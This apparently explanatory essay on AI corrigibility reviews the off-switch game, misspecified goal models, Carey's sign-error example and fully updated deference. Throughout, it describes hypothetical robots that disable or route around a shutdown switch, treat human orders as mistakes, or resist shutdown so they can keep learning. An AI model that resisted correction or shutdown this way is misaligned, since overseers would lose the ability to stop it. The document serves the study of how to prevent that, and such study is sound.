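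People may also still be learning what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) first assumes only that the person has *no regret*, meaning that her average reward eventually approaches the best achievable. This is too weak to recover her preferences in general. A diner who has learned to avoid a bad restaurant stops going there, so her behaviour doesn't show whether the restaurant is slightly worse than the others or terrible. If she is Boltzmann-rational instead, she still goes occasionally, and the paper bounds the error in the inferred reward in terms of how often she visits each state. However, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which is hard to reconcile with her still learning.

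*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann model but lets β depend on the context, so that choices get less weight where people are likely to be biased. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B when they have time to think, but only 30% do when rushed, and the learner has equally many choices of each kind. With a single β, the learned reward is higher for B, because A wins only 45% of the choices. With β = 1 for the careful choices and 0.1 for the rushed ones, the learned reward is 0.32 higher for A.

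The correction requires some careful choices about the same options. If the learner had only rushed choices, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 would raise B's inferred lead from 0.85 to 8.5, because people this inconsistent would agree 70% of the time only if their preference were strong.

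## Does a learner with the wrong family still accept correction?

A machine that has inferred the wrong goals does less harm if people can still stop it. Nate Soares and co-authors (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" (quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020). But almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

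*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way round this. If a machine aims only to do what a person wants, but is unsure what that is, the person's decision to switch it off is useful information.

### The value of letting someone else decide

In their game, a robot considers an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait while she decides whether to press the switch. If she is rational, she presses it exactly when U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

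$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Suppose the robot's belief is normal with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain is then

$$g=\sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)-\mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma),$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, this is 2 × 0.352 − 0.309 = 0.40. With σ = 0.2, it is 0.2 × 1.487 × 10⁻⁶ − 2.867 × 10⁻⁷, or about one hundred-millionth.

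Human error can outweigh a gain this small. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person errs mostly when little is at stake. Under the simpler assumption that she makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability, waiting beats acting only if that probability is below g/(μ + 2g).

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief (mean 1) | Gain from waiting for a rational person | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
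|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.00000001 | 1 in 100 million |

Sometimes a robot should act without waiting for human approval. In an example from the paper, a car driving a toddler to preschool has a clear task, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

### A belief that narrows around the wrong value

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work. To see its effect, suppose a household robot plans to throw out a pile of old letters. Its prior for what this is worth to their owner has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The robot learns from her reactions when it clears other clutter, each of which is a reading of how much she likes tidiness, with a noise standard deviation of 2. After 99 readings that average 1, its estimate is still 1 and its standard deviation is 2/√100 = 0.2. But the letters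 have sentimental value, which the robot's model family leaves out, so throwing them out is really worth −1.

A posterior narrows whether or not the model family contains the truth. Both before and after the 99 readings, the owner would gain 1 by saving her letters if the robot asked her. But the robot's estimate of the gain from asking has fallen from 0.40 to one hundred-millionth.

The robot would also interpret her objection differently after 99 readings. Suppose it assumes she makes the wrong choice 1% of the time. If she reached for the switch at the start, Bayes' rule would make the robot 98% sure that throwing out the letters was bad. If she reached for it after the 99 readings, the robot would be 99.997% sure she was making a mistake.

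A designer could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty reduced the value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Robots that take orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step, infers the person's goals from her orders so far, and decides whether to obey. If its model is correct and she sometimes makes mistakes, the best such robot does better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

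Disobeying orders can backfire when the robot's model of the person's goals is wrong. In the paper's simulations, those goals depended on ten features of the available actions. A robot that knew about too few features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than one with the correct model, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

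A small example shows why missing features reduce obedience. Suppose a robot can take a slow, medium or fast route, and the only feature it knows about is speed. A person orders the medium route because it is scenic. The fast route is best if speed is good and the slow route is best if speed is bad, so no preference about speed makes the medium route the single best choice. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake. If it also had a feature for scenery, even one it knew nothing about yet, it could explain the order and would have a reason to follow it.

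If the robot uses maximum likelihood, a wrong assumption about the person's consistency does no harm, because it again only rescales the inferred goals and doesn't change the robot's actions. A Bayesian robot can act differently because its prior doesn't rescale along with the likelihood.

### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a single programming error can entirely remove a robot's reason to defer. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general setting to which the off-switch game belongs. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The person knows θ, so she knows whether the risky action gains 2 or loses 50. But in one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes the risky action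 is worth either 2 or 54.

The faulty robot therefore prefers the risky action whatever θ is. It allows for a chance of less than 1% that the person gives a random order, so when she tells it to play safe or shut down, it concludes that the order was random. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. All the other cases together can raise it by at most 1.45, so she loses at least 1.05 on average, whatever orders she gives.

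Extra uncertainty about θ wouldn't help here. Both values in the faulty robot's family are positive, so max(U, 0) always equals U and the robot gains nothing by letting the human decide. The true value, −50, isn't in the family, so no order from the human can give it any probability.

### Fully updated deference

Even without a programming error, a machine may do better to stop people from switching it off, learn about their goals in some other way, and then act on what it learns. This objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has two remaining theories of what people want, red paperclips or yellow staples, and assigns them equal probability.

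Suppose an AI thinks people want either paperclips or staples, and considers the two equally likely. If it picks one and acts, it expects to achieve half of the possible value. If it expects people to achieve 70% of that value by switching it off and pursuing their goals themselves, it expects shutting down to be better than guessing. But if it can resist shutdown, find out which theory is right and then act, it expects to achieve nearly 100%, so it expects resisting to be better still. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, nothing it learns will correct the mistake, because it considers no other theory.

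In the off-switch game, the robot cannot learn more after disabling the switch, because the human's decision is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, argued in a reply to Astral Codex Ten that a rule for learning human values is real progress, just as writing a correct square-root algorithm is progress over guessing the root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule is probably much simpler than human values, but answered that it doesn't help with shutdown if it learns the wrong thing. Russell also maintained that the AI would still let people switch it off, because it would start from a weak prior and converge only gradually. This works while the AI is unsure and people are its best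 source of information, but not once it has converged on a wrong goal.

Another reply to the objection is that a machine that has really learned what people want has no reason to keep deferring, and the results of Milli and colleagues show that deferring anyway would make people worse off. This is right if the model family contains the truth, but a machine with the wrong family can become just as confident, and its posterior doesn't show whether the family is wrong. A commenter in the forum thread *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find the objection very compelling, but agrees that uncertainty about goals makes a difference only while there is still something to learn.

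*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine of this kind shuts down appropriately if four conditions hold. These include that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed. The latter would fail if, for example, she pressed the switch because she smelled smoke that the machine couldn't detect.

### A wider family

Milli and colleagues recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few, which would keep the robot here from throwing out the letters. Suppose its family includes a term for sentimental value, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and none of the 99 readings involves that term. The standard deviation for throwing out the letters is then √(0.2² + 2²) = 2.01, and the gain from asking stays at 0.40.

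But somebody has to think of the missing term, or at least include one general enough to cover it. Carey objects that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Its designers would have to approximate, and the errors could cause the same failure.

### Noticing a correction that nothing explains

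A robot could also check whether any goal in its family explains what a person does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the Boltzmann model, but the robot infers the consistency parameter β together with the goal instead of treating β as fixed. If even the best-fitting goal requires a very low β, the person's behavior looks almost random under every goal in the family, which suggests that the right goal is missing.

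When a person corrects a moving robot by pushing its arm, the robot compares her push u with the weakest push u* that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. The estimate of β is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2}.$$

A push 10% stronger than necessary gives an estimate about 14 times as high as a push twice as strong as necessary. Someone who pushes mostly sideways, for instance, probably isn't trying to lower the cup. The robot then changes its inferred goal only to the extent that it judges the correction to be about something in its model.

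The researchers tested this on a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm's model covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm away from the laptop, and 10 of their demonstrations led to high confidence in the right goal. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the model left out, the robot had low confidence in every goal. But from another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal from them.

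Twelve other people then corrected the arm while it was learning. When they corrected something outside its model, the new method left the arm significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a method with a fixed β did (p = 0.001). The two methods did not differ significantly when people corrected something inside its model. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but didn't feel that the arm understood them better.

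Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β could also mean that the Boltzmann model is wrong, and that a very flexible family nearly always contains some goal that explains a single correction. A wider family therefore makes the test less sensitive, and the robot needs more varied data to detect that the family is missing something.

Milli and colleagues propose a similar test. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen to follow each one if that had been the first order it received. If it often wouldn't have, it stays obedient from then on. In simulations this helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. Carey points out that the test fails if the robot can't tell two actions apart. If a person always orders the good one and the robot always performs the bad one, the robot will think it predicts her perfectly.

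Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that detects a problem might stop and ask, or in some applications dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing an attempt to switch the robot off could be disastrous, though dismissing a strange push may be sensible. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to wait for a person it considers unreliable. A low β could therefore make the robot less willing to defer just when its own model is wrong, unless its designers make low confidence a reason to obey.

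### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

The simplest alternative is to program the robot to shut down whenever someone tells it to. In Carey's example, the person can then order the safe action followed by shutdown. She gets 1 from a correct robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route on which the shutdown switch doesn't work, it takes that route and she incurs the losses again.

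Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a large enough reward makes the correct robots shut down too. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two subtler approaches. *Indifference* adjusts the reward so that the robot expects the same amount whether or not it shuts down. *Ignorance* makes the robot act as if nobody would ever switch it off, so it has no reason to prevent a shutdown. Carey tested a simple version of indifference that compensates the robot once it reaches a point where people can switch it off. The robot accepted the switch if avoiding it had a small drawback, but avoided it if that brought a small benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

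Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that overrides everything else even if the prior and the reward are wrong. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

Designers must also decide how a machine may influence the people at the switch. One set of requirements from Thornley forbids it from trying to prevent or cause a press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing one, since it might be good for a machine to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. A machine with the wrong family could do this only if it could recognise the catastrophe using its models, and the robot in the example didn't recognise the loss of the letters.
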